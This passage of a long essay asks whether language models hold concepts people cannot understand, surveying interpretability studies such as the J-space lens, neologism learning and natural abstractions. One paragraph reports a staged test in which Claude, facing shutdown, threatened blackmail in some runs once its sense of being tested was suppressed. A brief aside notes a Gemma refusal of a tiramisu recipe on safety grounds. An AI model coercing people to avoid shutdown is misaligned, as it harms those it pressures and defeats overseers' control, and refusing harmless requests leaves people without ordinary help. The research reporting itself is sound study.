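AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it is not very surprising that it found ideas of its own. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they should have many human concepts, and they can answer questions about what they are doing. Even so, much of their internal processing is never put into words. This does not by itself show that people could not understand it.

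### Words inside the model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic use a tool called the Jacobian lens to look inside Claude for content that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

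The calculation here runs from the residual stream at a middle layer to the residual stream at the last layer, where the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that raising one number in the middle layer by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 after one prompt, by 0.2 after another and not at all after a third. The average rise is 0.2, twice the size of the push, so the lens gives that number a weight of 2 when it scores "spider". The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each, so that the peculiarities of one prompt would count for little. For activations *h* at layer ℓ, the scores are, apart from some rescaling,

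scores = *W* *J*_ℓ *h*

where *J*_ℓ is the averaged Jacobian and *W* is the model's own table for turning last-layer activations into token scores. The tokens with the highest scores make up a short list of words that anyone can read.

Each token therefore has a direction in the activations, like an entry in a feature dictionary that is already labelled. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call what a sum of so few directions can capture the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations.

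This small share affects the answers considerably. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When the team replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

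A further test compared the J-space with everything outside it. The researchers built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the step in different ways. They then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

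### What the model does without them

The team also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing its ten most active directions at every token, across a band of layers, except those for any word the model was about to output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. Claude's summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller, unmodified model. But Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

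A model can use the same piece of information inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

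In another experiment, Claude had to continue a text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires keeping track of roughly how many characters are already on the line. No number words appeared in the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude directly how long the line was, number words appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

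### Unreported but understandable

The line count shows why a model's failure to put a concept into words is poor evidence that the concept is alien. The model uses the number of characters so far in the line without any readable trace of it in the J-space, yet any child who can count would understand the concept. Researchers could design the experiment only because they already knew what to look for. People's knowledge of their own grammar is similar. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", and most of them couldn't state the rule, but linguists have written it down.

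Concepts that people have names for can also have most of their variance outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's full representation of ordinary concepts, by asking it to talk about each one, only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance was inside the J-space. The 90 per cent of variance outside the J-space therefore doesn't mean that nine concepts in ten have no words. The lens, in its basic form, also has only one direction per token, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens, even if the model can say that name.

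The lens could not identify an alien concept because it can output only words from the model's existing vocabulary. For an activation that represented an alien concept, it would still return a list of words, perhaps largely unrelated ones. But an incoherent list could also come from an ordinary concept that the lens decodes poorly, which seems to be the case for all the lists from roughly the first third of the layers.

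### How much reading would be enough?

If deliberate reasoning passes through the J-space, the volume of material to read is a smaller barrier than the size of a feature dictionary suggests. For a 1,000-token answer, 25 words at each of 25 layers for every token comes to 625,000 words, which would take about 42 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is manageable even before removing repeats and near-synonyms, which would make up most of the words.

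A rougher reading can also be useful. Anthropic describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Claude never threatened blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" were in its J-space before it had written anything. When the team turned off the directions for such words, Claude threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test, and the team could find the clue to this without tracing any circuits.

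Anthropic invited several outsiders to comment on the study. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that the study applies to Claude, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when a small shared "workspace" broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but doubt that the likeness is complete. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and all or nothing, which the study had not fully demonstrated in Claude. Activity in the brain's workspace also sustains itself through loops between regions, and Claude largely lacks such loops. Claude's 25 concepts are also far more than the three or four that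 people can keep in mind.

Further analyses answered some of these objections. When the evidence was ambiguous, the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation in the later layers, and the 25 or so words reduced to about six distinct ideas across all layers. The objections mostly concern whether Claude resembles a conscious brain, which matters little for interpretability, but the second result helps anyone who has to read the lists of words.

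Dehaene and Naccache make another observation that bears more directly on the volume barrier. Earlier work found that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them, and they suspect that the J-space has a similar limit. The arithmetic in Gurnee and colleagues' own study fits this. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers, but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. A reader of the J-space sees the result of each stage but has to guess the method, and nobody would have guessed the clock arithmetic described earlier.

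The lens probably also misses some habits. The model with trained-in biases added chocolate to recipes largely through features that are active in ordinary recipes. Gurnee and colleagues report that in a model trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", so it can reveal a general disposition of this kind. But if a dangerous habit had become as automatic as continuing in Spanish, the lens might show nothing when the model acted on it.

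We also don't know how much reasoning takes place in words. The swap experiments used prompts whose hidden step was a familiar word such as "spider" or "China", because the researchers needed to know what to swap, so they couldn't test steps that have no name. Even for concepts with names, the method worked well for countries and poorly for small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a way that the lens doesn't detect. The suppression experiment is better evidence that reasoning needs the J-space, because it doesn't depend on choosing a hidden step in advance, but it doesn't establish that the readable words carry all of the reasoning.

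### Concepts with no human counterpart

*Xeno-Interpretability* considers the possibility that some of a model's concepts would remain untranslatable even if researchers had complete access to its activations and the model tried to report everything. It calls the distinctions that a model uses but people can't adequately interpret "xeno-representations", and the set of them *X*.

*X* includes more than alien concepts in the strict sense. AlphaZero's manoeuvre with the bishop had no counterpart among human concepts until a grandmaster studied it, so it would have belonged to *X* until then. *Too Many Features or Alien Concepts* expresses the hope that people will eventually understand some of these representations.

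*Xeno-Interpretability* argues from counting that there is room for such things. A network with *N* possible internal states allows 2^*N* ways of sorting those states into two groups, and each way is a possible property. With only 1,000 states, that makes about 10^301 properties. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so nearly all the properties have no description that short. But nearly all of them are also arbitrary groupings that would be of no use to any network. The paper accepts this and treats whether trained models contain *X* as an open empirical question.

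Being new is not enough to put a concept in *X*. A mermaid is an invention, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it, since it combines parts of both. The paper contrasts this with what might lie between two concepts that people never place on one scale. Halfway between love and hate there is something like ambivalence. Nobody has an idea of what is halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems cannot prove about themselves. If a model represents the two as points *z*_A and *z*_B, however, the midpoint exists:

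*z* = ½*z*_A + ½*z*_B

Any two points have a midpoint, so its existence is not interesting until someone shows that the model uses it, for instance by showing that moving activations there changes the output in a consistent way.

A more plausible case is a feature that responds to a broken promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People would probably call this feature "an expectation that turns out wrong", but the model might be following a more exact pattern that the phrase only approximates. The only way to find out whether people can learn the exact pattern is to try to teach it to them.

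All of these cases are hypothetical. *Xeno-Interpretability* contains no measurements of any model, and one of its imagined xeno-representations, a structure that makes distant words share a spelling feature, can by its own account be fully described in human terms. The paper proposes that researchers look for structures that recur across many contexts, check that altering them has specific effects that random alterations of the same size do not have, and only then ask what they mean. A structure would be a candidate xeno-representation if it remained stable while every attempt to label it was weak or inconsistent.

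Starting from the model instead of a list of human concepts helps researchers avoid finding only what they were looking for. But weak labels can have causes other than alien concepts, as they do in feature dictionaries. Even if researchers ruled those causes out, people might still be able to learn a candidate concept in a few hours of lessons, and the procedure has no teaching stage to test this.

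### New words for machine concepts

People may fail to describe some machine concepts only because they lack the words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind propose coining them. Chess players have terms such as "fork" and "pin", without which discussing a game would take far longer, and the researchers think people will need a similar vocabulary for machines. They also hope new words will discourage a common mistake. A researcher who finds a "sentiment neuron" tends to assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment, and an invented name would be a reminder to check.

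Researchers teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary with its own embedding, then adjusting only that embedding until prompts containing the word make the model more likely to give one kind of response than another. Nothing else in the model changes, so a prompt without the word gives exactly the same result as before.

Two of the three experiments taught Google's Gemma model new words for human concepts. One word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length, which it had never done on the test questions without the word. Another made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even a hundred guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have had a 69 per cent chance. The new word spread out Gemma's guesses and greatly improved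 its chances.

Only the third experiment tried to convey a concept from the machine to humans. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When the prompt asked for an answer that was "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and one request, for a tiramisu recipe, led to a refusal on safety grounds. The word captured some of Gemma's own standard, but the difference in ratings was modest.

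Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a small Gemma model what its new words meant. They trained seven words on sets of answers with some known property, and measured how much of the distance to those answers each word covered:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training answers − ordinary score)

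Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for one word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

The team then asked Gemma a series of questions about each word, had a stronger model condense the answers into a description, and used the description in place of the word. They also tried single words that Gemma gave as synonyms.

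| Property of the training answers | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemma had seen no descriptions of the words during training, so an average of 83 per cent is impressive. But the description built from Gemma's replies for "uses the word 'like' a lot" closed only a third of the gap, even though this must be among the easiest concepts for a person to learn. The description for wrong answers worked even better than the word itself, but it contained instructions such as to output one random word or a string of random characters. Following these instructions produces wrong answers, but someone who read them would get a mistaken idea of what the word had meant in training.

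Sometimes a word works for models even though it makes no sense to people. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". The concept behind this one is brevity, so an unintelligible word can stand for a familiar idea.

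### A word without the concept

Someone can use a new word to ask Gemma for an answer that is good by Gemma's own standard, and get one, without knowing what that standard is. Training adjusted the numbers that represent the word until Gemma responded to it in the desired way, but this taught the user nothing about what the word means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. They expect new words to help most with concepts just beyond what a learner already knows.

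A person may understand the definition of a new word and still be unable to apply it. In the later study, one word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This is the closest the study came to a machine concept. The word got Gemma to produce such answers with a success rate of 67 per cent, against 28 per cent for a handful of examples. But a person who knows the definition may have no idea which of two answers Gemini would assign a higher probability, and so would fail the test of predicting new cases that Kim and colleagues suggest for lessons in machine concepts. Neither study gave people such a test, so neither shows that a new word has taught anybody a machine concept.

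Researchers could also train a word for an alien concept the same way as for a familiar one, since they need only examples of the behaviour it produces. Naming a concept is therefore no evidence that people can learn it. A word can still help them learn it, because they can use the word to collect examples, compare notes and ask the model for an answer that is good by its standard but short.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept, including a machine's, may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They compare this to having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. If they are right, a new word for a machine concept abbreviates such a description, and the difficulty with the concept is the description's length.

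## Whether an alien concept is only a very long definition

If every machine concept has a description in ordinary language, however long, then the volume barrier may be the only barrier. One argument that such descriptions always exist needs no experiments. A network is a finite sequence of additions, multiplications and simple rules such as setting negative numbers to zero, and people learn these operations at school. A researcher could therefore define any feature by writing out each step of arithmetic from the input to the feature's activity. People could understand every step, so if the concept still seemed alien, the reason would have to be the definition's length.

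*Xeno-Interpretability* argues that models may have untranslatable concepts, but it mostly accepts that an alien concept is only a very long definition. Its counting argument is strongest when it treats a network's possible internal states as infinite, because some groupings of those states then have no finite description. But computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and any grouping of them can be defined by listing its members. The paper concludes that for real networks the issue becomes description length.

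### Twenty familiar features

Suppose a model that reads emails has twenty yes-or-no features that anyone can understand, such as whether the email mentions money and whether it has an attachment. It also has a feature, K, whose activity depends only on those twenty. A table can then define K completely by listing whether K is active for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. Reading the table at one row per second would take about 291 hours.

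Some tables have a short rule. For example, K might be active whenever an odd number of the twenty features are present, a property called parity. This rule is correct for every row, but it is short only for people who have the idea of an odd number. Someone who could only list the combinations that activate K would need 524,288 entries, and couldn't merge any of them because changing a single feature always changes whether K is active. Similarly, the neurons in the network that adds modulo 113 look strange, but the idea of angles reduces the network's method to a few lines.

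Most tables have no short rule. Suppose someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for each row, which gives about 350 pages of ones and zeros. Any other definition can also be written in ones and zeros, and there are far fewer short strings than tables, so in any given language fewer than one table in a thousand has a definition that saves more than ten of the 1,048,576 digits. If K were defined by such a table, it would depend only on familiar things and every row would be easy to read, but nobody could say what K was without more or less reproducing the table.

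A network is unlikely to learn such a concept from examples. The coin tosses it has seen carry no information about the others, so it could memorise rows but not predict new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model generalises by learning structure, which they equate with compressibility. Something is compressible if a shorter description can reproduce it. If so, a concept that helps a network with new inputs should have a definition shorter than its table. That definition may still be too long for people to understand, since one 90 per cent shorter than this table would fill 35 pages.

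A concept could also have a short rule with many exceptions. K might follow parity except in 1,000 rows that have nothing in common. Listing those rows would take 20,000 digits, or about seven pages. Someone who knew only the parity rule would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model does in the 1,000 exceptions.

### Sharing the work

In these examples, a single concept has a long definition, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet's feature dictionary is long because it has many entries. A team may not be able to divide up one concept the way it can divide up a dictionary, where each person can read some of the entries without knowing what the others found.

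Suppose two readers want to know whether K is active for an email, and each looks at ten of the twenty features. If K is parity, the first reader only needs to report "odd" or "even" for the second to work out the answer. If K is a coin-toss table, the first reader's ten features have 1,024 possible combinations, and almost certainly any two of these give different results for at least one combination the second reader might have. The first reader therefore has to pass on all ten answers, and the second has to use the whole table. Adding readers could make looking up rows faster, but it wouldn't give any of them a simpler idea of K to learn.

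Even if an alien concept is only a very long definition, it differs in practice from a long list of simple concepts, because hiring more people to interpret it doesn't help. The long circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku could resemble either one, depending on whether they divide into modules with short summaries.

These tables are invented, but there is a proof that some explanations must be long. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations so faithful that a computer could use them to calculate the AI's probability for every possible answer. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

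length of explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the right answers

Surprise measures how low a probability the AI gave the right answer. A probability of 1 in 8 means 3 bits of surprise. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. The explanation provides the AI's probabilities, and with those, a code about as long as the surprise can pick out the right answer. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so on average their combined length can't be much less than the complexity.

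If the right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and an average surprise of 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop expecting complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

That may be good advice, but the inequality gives it limited support. Eight thousand bits is only about 1,000 characters of plain text. Since one can always describe an answer by writing it out, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical answer. It also applies to the whole AI, so it doesn't distinguish a model with many simple concepts from a model with one enormous concept.

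### Following a definition is not understanding it

The argument from finite arithmetic shows that people could write down a definition and follow it. One objection is that following a definition isn't the same as understanding it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that any network could in principle be converted into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements, which people could read but would not understand. The philosopher John Searle made a related point with his Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The replies make sense to people outside, but Searle says the person inside still understands no Chinese.

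A person who looks up K in its coin-toss table is in much the same position. They would get every new email right, and so pass the prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose for lessons in machine concepts, but only if they could keep using the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly observe that compressing a document into a zip file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

A short definition can also be hard to use, so description length alone doesn't measure how hard a concept is. "White can force a win from this position" is a few words long, and the rules of chess add only a page or two. Anyone can understand the definition, but in many positions not even a world champion can tell whether it applies, because checking would take too much calculation. The difficulty still comes from an amount, but it is the amount of calculation rather than the length of the definition.

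*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the remark that Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of description length, captures the amount of information but not the difficulty of understanding it. The paper suggests measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it, and speculates that a student below a certain level could never understand some algorithms. If so, extra time wouldn't make up for a lack of intelligence, and treating an alien concept as only a long definition would leave out how much intelligence it takes to understand. But the paper offers no evidence of such a threshold.

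A concept with a long definition isn't always hard to learn, either. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist arriving in the year 500 with some electronics and struggling to explain how they work. (It calls such concepts "alien", but in the stricter vocabulary they are unfamiliar.) A definition of a transistor that used only the ideas of that time would be enormous. But students learn about charge first, then current, then semiconductors, and each new definition is fairly short because it uses the earlier ones.

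Intermediate concepts save the most effort when they are reusable. Suppose a hundred definitions all contain the same 10,000-word passage. Repeating it in full takes a million words, but if people learn it once and give it a name, it takes about 10,000. For a concept to be alien, people would have to be unable to reach it through any series of manageable intermediate steps. K's coin-toss table almost certainly qualifies, because it has no structure for intermediate concepts to capture. For a concept that a network uses, failing to find the steps doesn't prove that there are none.

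### Can people understand anything, given enough time?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the optimistic answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour if the system belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that class undefined and ask others to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it.

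They would give people enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. The meaning of the strong form depends on this help. If understanding means getting the right answer with unlimited time and paper, the strong form is true of any finite network, including one that contains K's coin-toss table. If understanding requires a concise explanation, that table is a counterexample, although trained networks may never contain anything like it.

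The weak form is easier to satisfy but less reassuring, because it could hold even if people missed rare cases such as the thousand exceptions to K's parity rule.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the universality of computers, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks people are similarly universal and can understand anything that has an explanation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he discussed an opposing view that he attributed to the astronomer Martin Rees. On that view, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, people might be unable to comprehend some extraterrestrial concepts, even with extra memory, because extraterrestrials' hardware is adapted to those concepts and ours isn't. Deutsch replied that this special hardware could only be another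 computer, so a general-purpose computer could do anything it could.

The discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* contains a good reply. A universal machine needs unlimited memory and complete freedom to load new programs, and people have neither. We can't wipe and reload our brains, and some of their structure may be fixed from birth. A limit on quantity then limits which concepts a person can have. Guinness World Records lists someone who recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory. K's coin-toss table contains as much information as about 315,000 decimal digits, and memorising it wouldn't reveal any pattern.

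Paper extends memory, but it may not extend understanding as much. According to another comment in the discussion, if a person needs pencil and paper to follow an explanation, the understanding may belong to the person and pencil together. Einstein's notes helped him understand because the important points ended up in his head. Universality therefore helps with concepts that people can learn in stages, keeping only the main points of each stage, but it doesn't establish that every concept can be learned this way.

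The philosopher Colin McGinn took a more pessimistic view in his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and he sees no reason why people should be free of such limits. He thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through perception, and neither leads to the property that connects them.

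McGinn's argument doesn't transfer easily to neural networks, because nobody can state the property he describes, whereas researchers have every weight and activation that defines a machine concept. His more general point still applies, because having these numbers doesn't guarantee that people can form the idea that would make sense of them. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch observes that people can't give an example of something they can't think of and can only notice their own confusion. Researchers studying a network can do a little better by measuring how much of a feature's activity their best explanation fails to predict.

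Closure is easier to picture if we imagine an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* tells stories in which ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to the colonies and then kill them. The ants can't understand the concept of an anteater farm, even after the fact. In other stories, a fungus wipes out many colonies, and the humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants.

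Ants can't read even a short definition, so the argument from finite arithmetic doesn't apply to them. People can use language and arithmetic to define concepts they have never encountered, which is a reason to doubt that any AI could be to us exactly as we are to ants. Conitzer considers a similar reply, that language, culture and some help from AI might let human understanding keep growing. He finds it fairly plausible, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond us. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what we can understand, since after a century of work we have made little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it.

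Quantum physics is an awkward example, however, because physicists can state the theory, teach it and use it to make extremely accurate predictions. They just lack a picture of it that feels natural. If that counts as a failure to understand, people could fail to understand a machine concept even when they could define it, predict it and use it in engineering. For checking a model's behaviour, that failure would matter much less than being unable to predict the concept at all.

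### The natural abstraction hypothesis

People may not need unlimited powers of understanding to interpret AI systems if those systems use much the same concepts as people do. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world will lead many different minds to converge on certain concepts. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of all its atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful, such as its size and speed of rotation, are enough to predict how it affects things at a distance. Any mind that wants to make such predictions with little computation has a reason to use those few numbers. The hypothesis also includes the claim that ordinary human concepts are roughly of this kind.

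If the hypothesis is true, most machine concepts will have short definitions in human terms. AISafety.info says the limited evidence from humans, animals and existing AI systems is consistent with it, but that there are no data for generally superhuman systems and no good technical definition yet. (Measured similarities between models are a separate matter, because two models could share a concept that no person can learn.)

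Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something more limited. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but use different hidden variables to explain everything the observations have in common. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out hers, whichever one he used. She can be sure exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

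- *Mediation.* To someone who already knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

For example, in a gas that has settled to the same temperature throughout, detailed measurements of either of two distant regions reveal the temperature. Once someone knows it, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other. Bob's variable has to account for everything the regions share, so it must determine the temperature. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's variable has to be recoverable from either.

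In interpretability, the AI is Alice and people are Bob. The theorem then guarantees that some machine concepts can be translated into human terms, but not that every concept an AI might find useful can be. For example, a biased coin's exact bias explains what two long series of its tosses have in common, but neither series determines the bias exactly, so the bias fails the redundancy condition.

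The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations. A superhuman AI would sometimes predict better than people, and alien concepts are most likely to be useful in those cases. Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit the length of the translation, so Alice's variable could depend on Bob's through a table as long as K's.

Wentworth expects AI systems to use concepts that people don't yet have but could use, much as people who had never seen snow would quickly recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. But he makes an exception for AI running on very large hardware, which might use abstractions that literally don't fit in a human brain. This exception fits the view that alien concepts are long definitions, because those abstractions would be beyond people because of their size.

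In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an opposing view, his best guess at what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, believes. On this view, advanced AI will use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth first gives an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language might be too long to fit inside the AI. He then says that the actual expectation is only that the translation would be long. He gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. As he presents it, then, even the opposing view is a claim about length, but it concerns translating human concepts into the AI's terms, whereas interpretability needs to translate the AI's concepts into ours.

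The first person to reply to the post, apparently Yudkowsky, agrees only in part. He expects some overlap in concepts used for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, and more divergence in concepts that involve actions or the AI itself. For instance, people have a general idea of something being "easy to understand", but an AI might lack that idea and instead sort things by how they respond to seven categories of methods.

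Concepts of this kind are hard to interpret because their definitions refer to the mind that uses them. "Easy for this model to process" is a short phrase, but working out what it covers may require running the model or knowing a lot about its internals. The same is true of the word Gemma learned for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

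Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. To interpret speakers, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards, because otherwise we couldn't connect their words with anything in the world. If we couldn't translate any of a supposed language, we would have no grounds for calling it a language or for saying that its speakers had concepts different from ours.

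Language models don't fit the extreme case, since people can translate most of what they write. Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation show a difference in concepts, because a difference in beliefs could usually explain the same evidence. If a model applies "dangerous" to some harmless chemicals, for example, it may have a different concept of danger, or it may have the ordinary concept and be wrong about the chemicals.

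Researchers have access to evidence that is unavailable to Davidson's interpreter. The experiments that *Xeno-Interpretability* proposes could show that a model uses an internal structure even if every attempt to translate the structure had failed.

Davidson could still ask why anyone should call the structure a concept instead of a piece of machinery. The experiments can't fully settle this, but it may not matter much for safety. The dictionary imagined earlier, with one alien entry among fifty, would easily pass his test, because translating the other 49 gives good reason to think the model has concepts. The alien entry could still control what the model does, whether or not a philosopher would call it a concept.

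## Whether features grow stranger as models grow

A single alien concept could do a lot of damage, so it matters whether stronger models are likely to have more of them. In 2019, Olah predicted that as models get stronger, they would become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Hubinger reproduced Olah's curve of this prediction in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient is the weight of one input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused concepts that only roughly match. In his view, models with more capacity can express the real concepts, so they become easier to interpret until they reach about human level. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014,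 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. Beyond human level, he expected models' concepts to stay crisp but become less like ours, and so increasingly hard for people to learn.

### A vague intuition

Olah later warned people not to take the curve too seriously. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he said that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 and that it was only a vague intuition. He had seen a similar pattern in image models, though. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Larger networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He said these observations were not rigorous or systematic.

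He listed other possible causes. The weaker models may have memorised more of their training data or store more features in superposition. The trend may also be peculiar to image models. These explanations give much less reason to expect the rest of the curve. If InceptionV1 is easier to read only because it has less superposition, its concepts may be no more human than AlexNet's.

Nanda doubted that the dip exists in language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that today's large language models might still be at the bottom of the dip. This reply makes the curve hard to test, since a model that is hard to interpret could be in the dip or past the peak. Another commenter suggested separating the amount of a model's ability that people can explain from the share they can explain, which could fall even as the amount rose.

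Filan raised a different problem in his review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Even if a model uses human-like concepts, researchers may be unable to recover them. Human concepts are easy for people to understand, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Filan also doubted that image classifiers' concepts are as human as they look. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they get pictures that don't look like anything. He took this as a sign that nobody really understands what these neurons represent.

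### People predicting what activates a neuron

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret 767 randomly chosen units (neurons or their equivalents) from nine image classifiers, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

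When the examples were ordinary photographs, people scored about 80 per cent for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Two of the newest designs scored lower than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Training on 400 million images instead of one million did not raise scores. Units were no easier to read in models that classified images more accurately or made more human-like decisions, although the rising part of Olah's curve would suggest they should be.

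The study did not include AlexNet, so it doesn't contradict Olah's original comparison. But it suggests that the improvement he saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 did not continue.

Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the test used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, scores dropped sharply. When people had only computer-generated examples, they did little better than chance.

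The study also assumes that each unit represents one feature. If a unit mixes several familiar features through superposition, people will find it hard to interpret even though none of the features is strange. And 89 million parameters is very small by current standards. Testing larger models this way with human participants is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing a language model with two million neurons would cost about $7 million. Later studies mostly use automatic measures.

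### Neurons that recur across models

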